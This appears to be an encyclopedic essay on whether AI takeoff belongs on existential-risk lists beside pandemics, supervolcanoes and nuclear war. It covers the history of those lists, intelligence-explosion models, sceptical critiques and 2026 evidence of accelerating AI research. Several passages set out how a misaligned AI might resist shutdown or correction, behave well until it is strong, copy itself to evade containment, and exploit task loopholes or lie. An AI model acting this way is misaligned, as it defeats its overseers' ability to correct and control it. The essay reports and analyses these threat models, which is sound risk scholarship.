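# AI takeoff as an existential risk beside pandemics, supervolcanoes and nuclear weapons

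## AI takeoff and the lists of global catastrophes

AI takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to AI far beyond human ability, driven largely by AI systems doing AI research. It may take days, months or decades. People who worry about it fear that it will produce a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, with goals its makers got wrong and nobody able to stop it. Since about 2000, philosophers, foundations, government advisers and a medical journal have published lists of disasters that could wreck or end human civilisation. AI has usually appeared on them beside pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid impacts and nuclear war. It has usually looked like the odd entry because no one has ever seen a takeoff, whereas geologists can dig up the ash of past supereruptions and doctors have treated the victims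 of past pandemics.

Researchers disagree about whether AI takeoff belongs on lists of global catastrophes. Some consider it the most serious risk on them, because a machine that could outthink humanity and pursued the wrong goal would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake. Others think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, because people are numerous and scattered and no one has convincingly described how it would happen. A third group agrees that AI is dangerous but thinks takeoff is the wrong way to describe the danger. They expect the harm to come from deliberate misuse, war and the slow weakening of institutions that rely on AI systems. The people who compiled the lists also meant different things by "AI", and knowing what each meant makes the disagreement easier to follow.

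### Existential, catastrophic, out of control, misused

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its working definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each one. A stolen car is personal and endurable, the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal, because it destroys a people but humanity goes on. An existential risk is both global and terminal, an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of this definition matters a good deal for AI because it covers futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything.

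Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk. It covers serious harm to people worldwide, including disasters from which humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe but almost certainly not an existential one.

The U.S. Code, the compiled federal law of the United States, limits existential risk to events that could wipe out the human species and doesn't mention lost potential. A world in which machines ruled over surviving humans would therefore be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but only a global catastrophe under American law. Definitions of extinction also vary. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) note in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study from the research organisation RAND, that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

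Two more terms distinguish the ways AI could cause the harm. Loss of control is when AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI. For example, a terrorist who gets a chatbot to help design a virus is misusing it, even though the chatbot does what its user wants.

Takeoff does not determine which of these outcomes follows. It could leave people in charge, or it could give one government or company enormous power over everyone else, which would be misuse on the largest possible scale. People could also lose control of ordinary AI systems without a takeoff, if they had turned over enough decisions to them. When a list has an entry marked only "AI", it is worth asking which of these its compilers meant.

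### How AI came onto the lists

*The End of the World*, published by the philosopher John Leslie in 1996, was one of the first sober book-length catalogues of ways the world could end. Leslie mainly argues from probability that humanity's end may be nearer than people assume, but the book opens with a long survey of possible causes. The dangers Leslie thought people tended to overlook include computers that might displace humanity.

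Bostrom's paper six years later had more influence on later work. Bostrom argued that, apart from asteroids and comets, humanity had probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century. The first human-made one was the first atomic bomb test, when some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk because, in his view, a risk depends on what people have reason to believe at the time. This choice is contestable, and it matters because it allows the list to include a technology that nobody has built yet, as long as nobody can rule out the disaster.

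Such technologies fill much of the top of Bostrom's ranking of sudden ways for humanity to go extinct. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology (tiny self-copying machines that eat the biosphere) comes first and nuclear war second. Third is the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation and someone switches it off. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, one place above a genetically engineered germ and well above natural disease and asteroids. Bostrom left supervolcanoes off the list, grouping them with supernovae and solar flares as too unlikely to cause human extinction. He presents the order tentatively, as a basis for discussion, and nanotechnology, its first entry, now gets little discussion.

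The AI entry is short. Bostrom imagines people asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. This is a case of pure loss of control, since nobody in it intends harm. But Bostrom assumes that the superintelligence already exists and that its intellectual advantage gives it the power to carry out the plan. He says little here about takeoff, the process that would produce such a machine.

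The astronomer Martin Rees's *Our Final Century* (2003) and the American judge Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) soon brought the subject to general readers. Neither book focused on AI. Rees worried more about biotechnology in the hands of small groups or careless laboratories, and Posner discussed superintelligent robots only briefly, giving much more space to asteroids, bioterrorism and climate change. His contribution was to apply cost–benefit analysis to the whole class of catastrophes, on the ground that even a small chance of losing everything is worth paying to reduce.

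In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which specialists each wrote about one hazard. The editors admitted that the term "global catastrophic risk" lacked a sharp definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that superintelligence would be fatal by default, wrote the chapter on AI, which appeared alongside chapters on volcanoes and pandemics. He considered AI the most important of these hazards, and he warned readers against assuming that a machine able to improve itself would do so at a pace people could follow.

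The Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy set up in 2012, named twelve risks to human civilisation in a 2015 report. The list was in a form that newspapers could print, and Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015) reproduces it in its four groups. The "current" risks are nuclear war, global pandemics, extreme climate change, ecological catastrophe and the collapse of the global system. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are "exogenic" risks, which come from outside human affairs. AI is an "emerging" risk, together with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and a catch-all for uncertain risks. Bad global governance has a group to itself. The report's AI entry described takeoff without using the term: extreme intelligences that their makers could not easily control and that would probably act to make themselves more intelligent.

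In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that is now widely known outside the field. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...". Hundreds of AI experts and other notable figures signed it, as Willis and colleagues record. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

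The statement doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so someone who expects a takeoff could sign it, and so could someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a pathogen or that militaries will trust it with missiles. That breadth probably helped to attract signatures. The statement is good evidence that many experts take extinction from AI seriously, but we can infer little from it about how many of them expect a takeoff to be the cause.

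### What "AI" covers on the official and recent lists

In December 2022, a few months before the statement, the United States enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It orders the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks, with a report to Congress within a year and another every ten years. The Act defines these risks broadly, as those that may, "with varying likelihood", lead to the systemic failure of critical infrastructure or to significant harm to human civilisation. The U.S. Code gives six examples: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats "arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", whether intentional or accidental.

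That text does not mention AI, which was added in the assessment. Willis and colleagues, who carried out the work for the department, explain in a footnote that they took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and that they covered synthetic biology under pandemics. This left AI as the only subject under the sixth item on the list. The department and the emergency agency had asked for a focus on AI when they commissioned the study. The act therefore does not prove that Congress ranks AI with supervolcanoes, since officials and researchers made that choice afterwards.

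The main claim of RAND's AI chapter is that AI amplifies catastrophes people already fear, and little of the chapter concerns takeoff. A faulty decision-support system might falsely warn a commander of incoming enemy missiles. Drug-discovery software can propose poisons if its objective is changed. A farming system told to maximise output might speed up deforestation. AI might also destabilise markets, elections and power grids. The chapter stresses that existing and near-future systems would be enough for all of this, without a superintelligence. Even so, Willis and colleagues found inadequate evidence that these added dynamics would lead to global catastrophe within the thirty years specified in the law.

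Willis and colleagues discuss AI takeover in a dismissive section at the end, under the heading of global human disempowerment. They write that its likelihood over a hundred years is unknowable. Over thirty years, they see "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur", and they describe hypotheses about what an out-of-control system would do as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

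That probably deserves less weight than the RAND name suggests, because of the footnote.

Willis and colleagues cite two items for the thirty-year claim. One is about whether AI could be conscious, which has little bearing on whether people could lose control of it. The other is a paper arguing that sudden jumps in what language models can do may come from the way researchers measure them. That bears on how abrupt a takeoff would be, but not much on whether one could happen by the 2050s. The judgement also dates from 2024, and the field has moved a long way since. Willis and colleagues also found that in 2024 there was little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling about any kind of AI catastrophe, and that narrower finding does hold up.

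In the World Economic Forum's yearly survey, leaders and experts rate the severity of 33 global risks over several periods. To qualify, a risk need only threaten a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources. In the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), geoeconomic confrontation, the use of trade and finance as weapons, ranks first over two years. Adverse outcomes of AI rank 30th over two years and 5th over ten.

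The survey's AI category covers any kind of harm from AI, so a respondent worried about lost jobs or faked videos raises its rank just as much as one worried about extinction. The climb shows that respondents expect AI to do more damage later than soon, but it isn't a forecast of takeoff, because the survey doesn't record what damage they had in mind.

The AI entry in the Global Challenges Foundation's reports has changed in meaning over time. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* and *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* each had a chapter titled "Artificial intelligence", along with chapters on pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers five risks: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and "AI in military decision-making". It no longer has chapters on pandemics or supervolcanoes.

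Denise Garcia (2025), a political scientist at Northeastern University, wrote the AI chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*. It focuses on software that sifts intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. Such software leaves people less time to think. It can fail in situations unlike its training data, and an enemy can feed it false inputs. Garcia thinks the most serious long-term danger is linking it to the command of nuclear weapons, where a false alarm could start a war.

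Garcia describes escalation spirals that humans begin and then "cannot control". This sounds like the loss of control that Bostrom's story illustrates, and the outcome could be as bad, but the cause is different. In Garcia's account, the danger comes from machines that are fast and brittle, and no system has to be smarter than a person or have goals of its own.

The most recent list places AI higher than the others do. In October 2026 a commission convened by *The Lancet*, the British medical journal, presented 17 threats to human health in this century. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission defines threats as the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. For each threat, it estimated the gap between a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100, measured in disability-adjusted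 life years. Each of these is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The gap exceeded one billion such years for 15 threats, including obesity and natural pandemics.

The Commission places two threats above the rest because it thinks they have "extinction potential". One is "malicious AI, including using AI to create new bioweapons" (quoted in Dockrill, 2026, *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*), and the other is nuclear war and the famine that would follow it. The Commission discounted asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so improbable in this century. It left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural ones, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

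RAND estimates that a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years, which implies roughly a 1 in 200 chance of one before 2100. That chance is small but not negligible, so the case for leaving out supervolcanoes has to rest on how rarely an eruption would kill everyone. Mirror life was left out because nobody has made it, but that reason would also exclude superintelligence. The AI entry is about people using AI to do harm.

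Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces the odds behind the entry to a 2022 forecasting tournament and describes them as the chance of "AI-driven human extinction". That category is broader than malicious use and includes a takeoff. The Commission may therefore be supporting an entry about misuse with numbers that are partly about loss of control.

The lists also disagree about AI's neighbours.

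| List | What the AI entry covers | Pandemics | Supervolcanoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Superintelligence with mistaken goals | Engineered and natural, as separate entries | Left out as too unlikely |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2015, as listed by Common Dreams | AI that improves itself and escapes control | Included | Included |
| US law of 2022, in the U.S. Code | No mention by name; "emerging technologies" | Included | Included |
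| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Mainly AI worsening other hazards; takeover discussed briefly | Included | Included |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Military decision-making | No chapter | No chapter |
| Lancet Commission, 2026, as reported by Dockrill | Malicious use, including bioweapons | Natural ones, in the second tier | Left out as too unlikely |

Climate change appears in some form on all six lists, and so does nuclear war, if one counts the chapter on weapons of mass destruction in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report. AI appears on five and supervolcanoes on three. AI therefore now has a more secure place on such lists than supervolcanoes, which people use to make it look out of place, but AI takeoff does not. Takeoff, or the superintelligence it would produce, is the whole AI entry in 2002 and 2015, has a short section in 2024, and is absent from the entry's title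 on both 2026 lists. One likely reason is that AI became a working technology in those years, so list-makers who once had only thought experiments could write about systems that armies and companies use.

### What the hazards share, and where AI differs

Volcanoes and viruses are physically unrelated, but they appear on the same lists because each could affect people everywhere, each is rare at that scale, and nobody can practise for such an event. RAND estimates that an asteroid about three kilometres across, large enough for global devastation, strikes about once every ten million years. Bostrom explains that such events are hard to handle because people learned to cope with fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering many of them. People can't learn this way from an event that ends everything, because they would have no second attempt.

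Some hazards offer more practice than others. Anderson reports that the world lost roughly 500 million years of healthy life to COVID-19, and governments learned a good deal from it about worse pandemics. Volcanologists can study smaller eruptions, and the effects of nuclear explosions are well understood. AI has had small failures as well. Willis and colleagues offer the cautionary tale of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in a day in 2012 through a fault in new software. That was fair practice for an automated system going wrong faster than people can react, but it is close to useless as practice for takeoff, because the software was not intelligent and its owners could switch it off.

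AI differs first in its evidence. Impacts and supereruptions have left a geological record, but there is no record of anything like a takeoff. Evidence is also limited for man-made pandemics. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little for judging the risk from a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen (a disease-causing organism that people have deliberately altered or built). Excluding takeoff from the list because it has never happened would therefore make it hard to justify keeping man-made pandemics on it.

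Because AI is still being developed, it may also be the most preventable of the six hazards and the hardest to prepare for. No one knows a credible way to prevent a supereruption, but people could in principle decline to build a dangerous machine, and RAND's table of remedies includes a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist. For response and recovery, the table suggests stockpiles of food and medicine for nuclear war, and shared observations and warnings for volcanoes. The entry for AI is "not applicable", given the uncertainty about how a disaster would unfold.

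Prevention has a drawback, however, because people expect great benefits from AI and none from asteroids. AI might help to detect pandemics, track asteroids and limit climate change, as Willis and colleagues acknowledge, so slowing it down could leave the other hazards worse. AI is also more widely available than nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) contrasts nuclear weapons, which a relatively small number of actors control, with AI, which spreads quickly among states, companies and private groups.

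The last difference makes AI hard to list, because a list works best when its entries are separate and AI overlaps with other entries. The Lancet Commission's AI entry is partly about bioweapons, and Garcia's leads to nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* treats AI as a general-purpose capability that changes how other global risks emerge, spread and interact. If that is all AI does, it hardly needs its own entry, and a list could cover it under pandemics and war. Takeoff would need its own entry, because an AI system that escaped control would be a new source of harm even if it used a pathogen or a missile.

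## The case that AI takeoff is the gravest hazard on the list

The argument for ranking AI takeoff above every other hazard is a chain of five claims:

1. AI systems come to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so ability climbs far past the human level.
3. The resulting systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
4. They can prevent people from correcting them or switching them off.
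5. The loss is permanent.

Someone can accept the claims about speed and reject those about goals, so each needs its own support. Researchers now have some data on how much AI speeds up AI research, much of it from 2026. They still rely mostly on reasoning for the claims about goals and permanence, with some support from examples of small-scale misbehaviour in existing systems.

### Machines that design machines

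The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the first half of the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a still better machine, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) quotes the passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and spells out a step that Good left implicit, that the process repeats. Each system builds a successor that is better than it at building systems. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement.

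Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to build. If each new machine brought a smaller gain than the one before, the explosion could slow down and stop.

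Bostrom tried to fill that gap in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a simple relation:

speed of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Effort here means skilled design work, and resistance means how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, effort grows with the system's ability, and progress accelerates unless resistance grows just as fast. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. The relation between effort, resistance and progress is close to a definition, since anything that holds progress back counts as resistance. Researchers can use it to decide what to measure, but not to show that a takeoff will happen.

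Recent versions of the argument emphasize large numbers of AI workers more than one brilliant machine. The careers charity 80,000 Hours considers advanced AI the most pressing problem in the world. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* describes a loop that starts when AI systems can do all or most of the work of AI research. A company with one AI able to replace a human engineer could run thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of it at once. More efficient software would then allow more copies on the same chips.

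Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has done much of the current work on this. Its researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that, without a collective decision to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote that forecast in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and think the early stages of the loop are arguably already visible in the AI coding agents that AI engineers now depend on.

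### Goals that nobody intended

A fast takeoff would do harm only if the resulting systems' goals differed from people's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that they would differ. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, summarize the reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

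The argument starts from the point that an AI system's behaviour comes from automated training, not from engineers writing it line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs score well. Nobody can tell from the weights how the system would act in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants but produced people who use contraception.

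Scher and colleagues also point to current models, which sometimes exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. They argue that developers who can't fix these easier problems are unlikely to fix the harder ones in time. These failures are fair evidence that training leaves behaviour developers didn't intend, but much weaker evidence that future systems will have stable, long-range goals that conflict with human survival. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view that developers are off course.

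The claim that an AI system would resist correction doesn't assume that the system is hateful or conscious. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, has more resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A capable system might therefore resist being switched off as it would avoid any other obstacle. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that while such a system was still weak, its best strategy might be to behave well and wait until it was stronger. If so, good behaviour in tests would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. This also makes the claim hard to disprove, because a safe system and a dangerous one that was waiting would pass the same tests.

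Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept the reasoning about resources and shutdown only conditionally, because whether more control would help a system depends on its objective and the constraints on it. It doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power. They also warn against treating evidence for one step as evidence for the whole route to catastrophe.

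Speed matters to this half of the argument because it leaves less time to notice and fix mistakes. Ord gives several reasons to think recursive self-improvement could be extremely dangerous. It would probably speed up the growth of AI's abilities more than safety research or society's capacity to respond. Each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, so people would have little chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems caused. A single AI with the wrong goals could also deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

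### How fast the feedback could run

Bostrom's relation is more useful if we can measure resistance. One common model tracks software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work a company can get from a fixed set of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or run them twice as fast. The model assumes AI does all the research, so research speed is proportional to software efficiency.

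The pace of progress then depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. If r is 2, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, for efficiency to double once. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But research runs twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes only 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71, times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

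The table starts from a first doubling of twelve months.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Sum of all doublings, however many | About 41 months | No limit | No limit |

When r is above 1, each round is quicker than the last and the model produces an intelligence explosion. When r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. When r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI can speed up the search, so progress slows even though machines do all the work.

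The total of 41 months is a sign that the model must break down, because taken literally it means infinitely many doublings in that time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an even steeper version in 1985, in which the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed at the end of year four. In effect, he assumed no diminishing returns, so later doublings took no more research than earlier ones.

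Estimates of r are rough, because researchers have to infer it from past progress in algorithms and guess how much work went into that progress. In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If the first doubling took twelve months, all the doublings would fit into about 30 months at an r of 3.6 and about nine years at 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last. A company that had just automated all its research would probably start with a much shorter first doubling, which would shorten both totals in proportion. The middle estimate is so close to 1 that if it is even modestly too high, progress could slow down instead of exploding.

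This version leaves out the practical limit of computing power. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and more efficient software doesn't supply more chips for large experiments. Extra thinking adds little if good ideas are already waiting for the same machines.

Ord's main contribution concerns the generation time, his term for how long it takes to go once round the loop. An AI can rewrite the software around a language model in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Improving the main training of a new model takes months, and inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shrink it that far.

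Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, the loop gets shorter and growth accelerates. When the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential. Finally, progress levels off as the systems approach some ceiling, which might come from the physics of chips, the limits of neural networks, or a lack of training data about things people rarely write down. This ceiling could be well below the highest intelligence physically possible.

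Even if growth doesn't keep accelerating, people who fear a takeoff can still argue that AI will become too capable for people to control before anyone learns how to give it the right goals. A few years of fast exponential growth might be enough. A stronger reason to doubt their argument is that it concerns intelligence, while the model measures efficiency. Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might not make current systems excel at work where nobody can score the result automatically. But AI researchers could work on making systems smarter as well as cheaper to run, so in that respect the efficiency model may understate what is possible.

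### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and a gradual takeoff

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) is probably the best-known academic critique of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues, who take the risk of such an explosion seriously, cite it as one of the two pieces that might be the strongest against the idea. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) includes Thorstad among the sceptics who find that arguments for an intelligence explosion often rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth.

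Thorstad's first objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. Doubling chip density at the same steady rate now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more research effort than the last.

Defenders of the takeoff argument can accept all of that, because the feedback model already includes diminishing returns. Diminishing returns undermine the argument only if they are steep enough to push r below 1, and the chip example suggests they are not. An eighteenfold increase in researchers is about four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, which is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1. The example only partly supports the defenders, because chip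 progress also took enormous spending on factories, and AI software seems to have a much lower r than chips.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Suppose AI makes four-fifths of a research project instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then runs five times as fast, and no further improvement in AI will make it faster until someone speeds up the remaining fifth. That fifth would probably be experiments.

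If researchers' labour can substitute for computing power, a lab with more researchers needs fewer experiments, and AI could take off rapidly with existing chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this in 2025 using data from four leading AI companies. One way of fitting the data implied that labour and computing power are substitutes, but the result reversed when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. It is therefore still unclear whether a shortage of computing power would slow a takeoff.

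Thorstad also notes that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this point considerably. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, so a program whose rating rises by the same amount each year is multiplying its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor each year. The same progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds, and for most kinds of intelligence nobody knows which scale is the natural one. For the same reason, a curve that bends upwards on an AI benchmark doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is happening.

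Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, raised a different objection in 2018. He expected AI to transform the world, but not in a sudden leap. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving AI, somebody will build one that is merely good at it, and companies will already be using that one. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be much faster than current growth, which takes more than twenty years to double the economy.

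A gradual takeoff would make it less likely that one laboratory's machine surprises everyone overnight. People would see warning signs and could practise on weaker systems. But warnings help only if people act on them, and competing companies might not. Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how abrupt takeoff would be, but he did not think a gradual one would be safe.

### Evidence from inside an AI company

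This debate had almost no direct evidence until November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of research at Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers tasks with a clear measure of success.

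The figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

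A speed-up is evidence for a takeoff only if AI is causing it. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. The research organisation Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That is a reason for caution, because a single invention can speed up progress without any feedback loop. Reasoning models probably don't explain all of METR's result, though, because the first ones came out in late 2024, well inside METR's comparison period.

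The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz thinks that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. The distinction matters a great deal for takeoff because the feedback model predicts a rate that keeps rising when r is above 1, whereas a single jump would only move AI progress further along the same trend. One year of data is very little for telling the two apart.

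In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the doubling in the pace of AI progress is more significant than it sounds. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, she reasons, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

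Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter about equally, doubling or tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times, which she compares to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

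Cotra's arithmetic also supports Thorstad. On her figures, a tenfold increase in effective labour only doubled the pace of progress, as one would expect if experiments are a serious bottleneck. Her model implies that AI's contribution must keep growing to hold progress at the new rate, because the remaining ideas get harder. The loop accelerates only if each new model adds enough labour to more than offset this growing difficulty. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favours Cotra's reading in the short run but is little evidence about the longer path to superintelligence.

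Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI has automated that research. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought METR's results showed it had already met it.

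That filing is evidence of what a leading developer expects, and such a company knows things that outsiders don't. But the filing doesn't show that the forecast is correct, and the threshold concerns the speed of research, not superintelligence or loss of control. In an earlier case, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

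The METR study changed some minds. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Christiano, one of the main defenders of a gradual takeoff, now predicts very rapid progress, with a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz considers superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but less likely than not. Christiano's change of forecast is weaker evidence than a measurement, and it rests partly on the same study.

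### Why holders rank it above a supervolcano or a nuclear war

People who put AI takeoff at the top of the list argue that a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours could respond to our defences. If people cut the power to one data centre, it might already have copied itself to another, and if they found a defence that worked, it could look for a way round it. The ash from a supereruption could ruin harvests around the world for years, but the eruption would end by itself, and the volcano wouldn't respond if people moved their farms or shared their grain. This argument doesn't require AI takeoff to kill more people in its first week than a nuclear war would.

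The adversaries in a nuclear war are humans who need food and air, usually want something a dead planet couldn't give them, and have a limited number of missiles. Neither side has much reason to hunt down every survivor in a distant neutral country. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence might have such a reason, since surviving humans could build a rival AI. It might also kill people as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal. In either case, distance would not protect people as it does from fallout. This assumes that the system could act effectively everywhere in the physical world, the assumption that sceptics of extinction dispute most strongly.

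The most important difference between an AI takeover and the other hazards is whether humanity could recover. Scher and colleagues accept that AI could cause wars, engineered epidemics and economic collapse, but think humanity could probably survive all of these. Survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild over centuries, because the explosions would be over. After an AI takeover, the AI would still be there, probably growing more capable, and able to stop any attempt to regain control. Under Bostrom's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise distinguish permanent loss of human influence from extinction, and say it could happen amid material prosperity.

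These reasons explain why a takeoff that went wrong would be so bad, but not how likely one is. The argument needs all five claims to be true, so doubts about each one compound. Someone who gave each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent each, it would be about 3 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they show how two people who disagree moderately about each claim can disagree widely about the conclusion.

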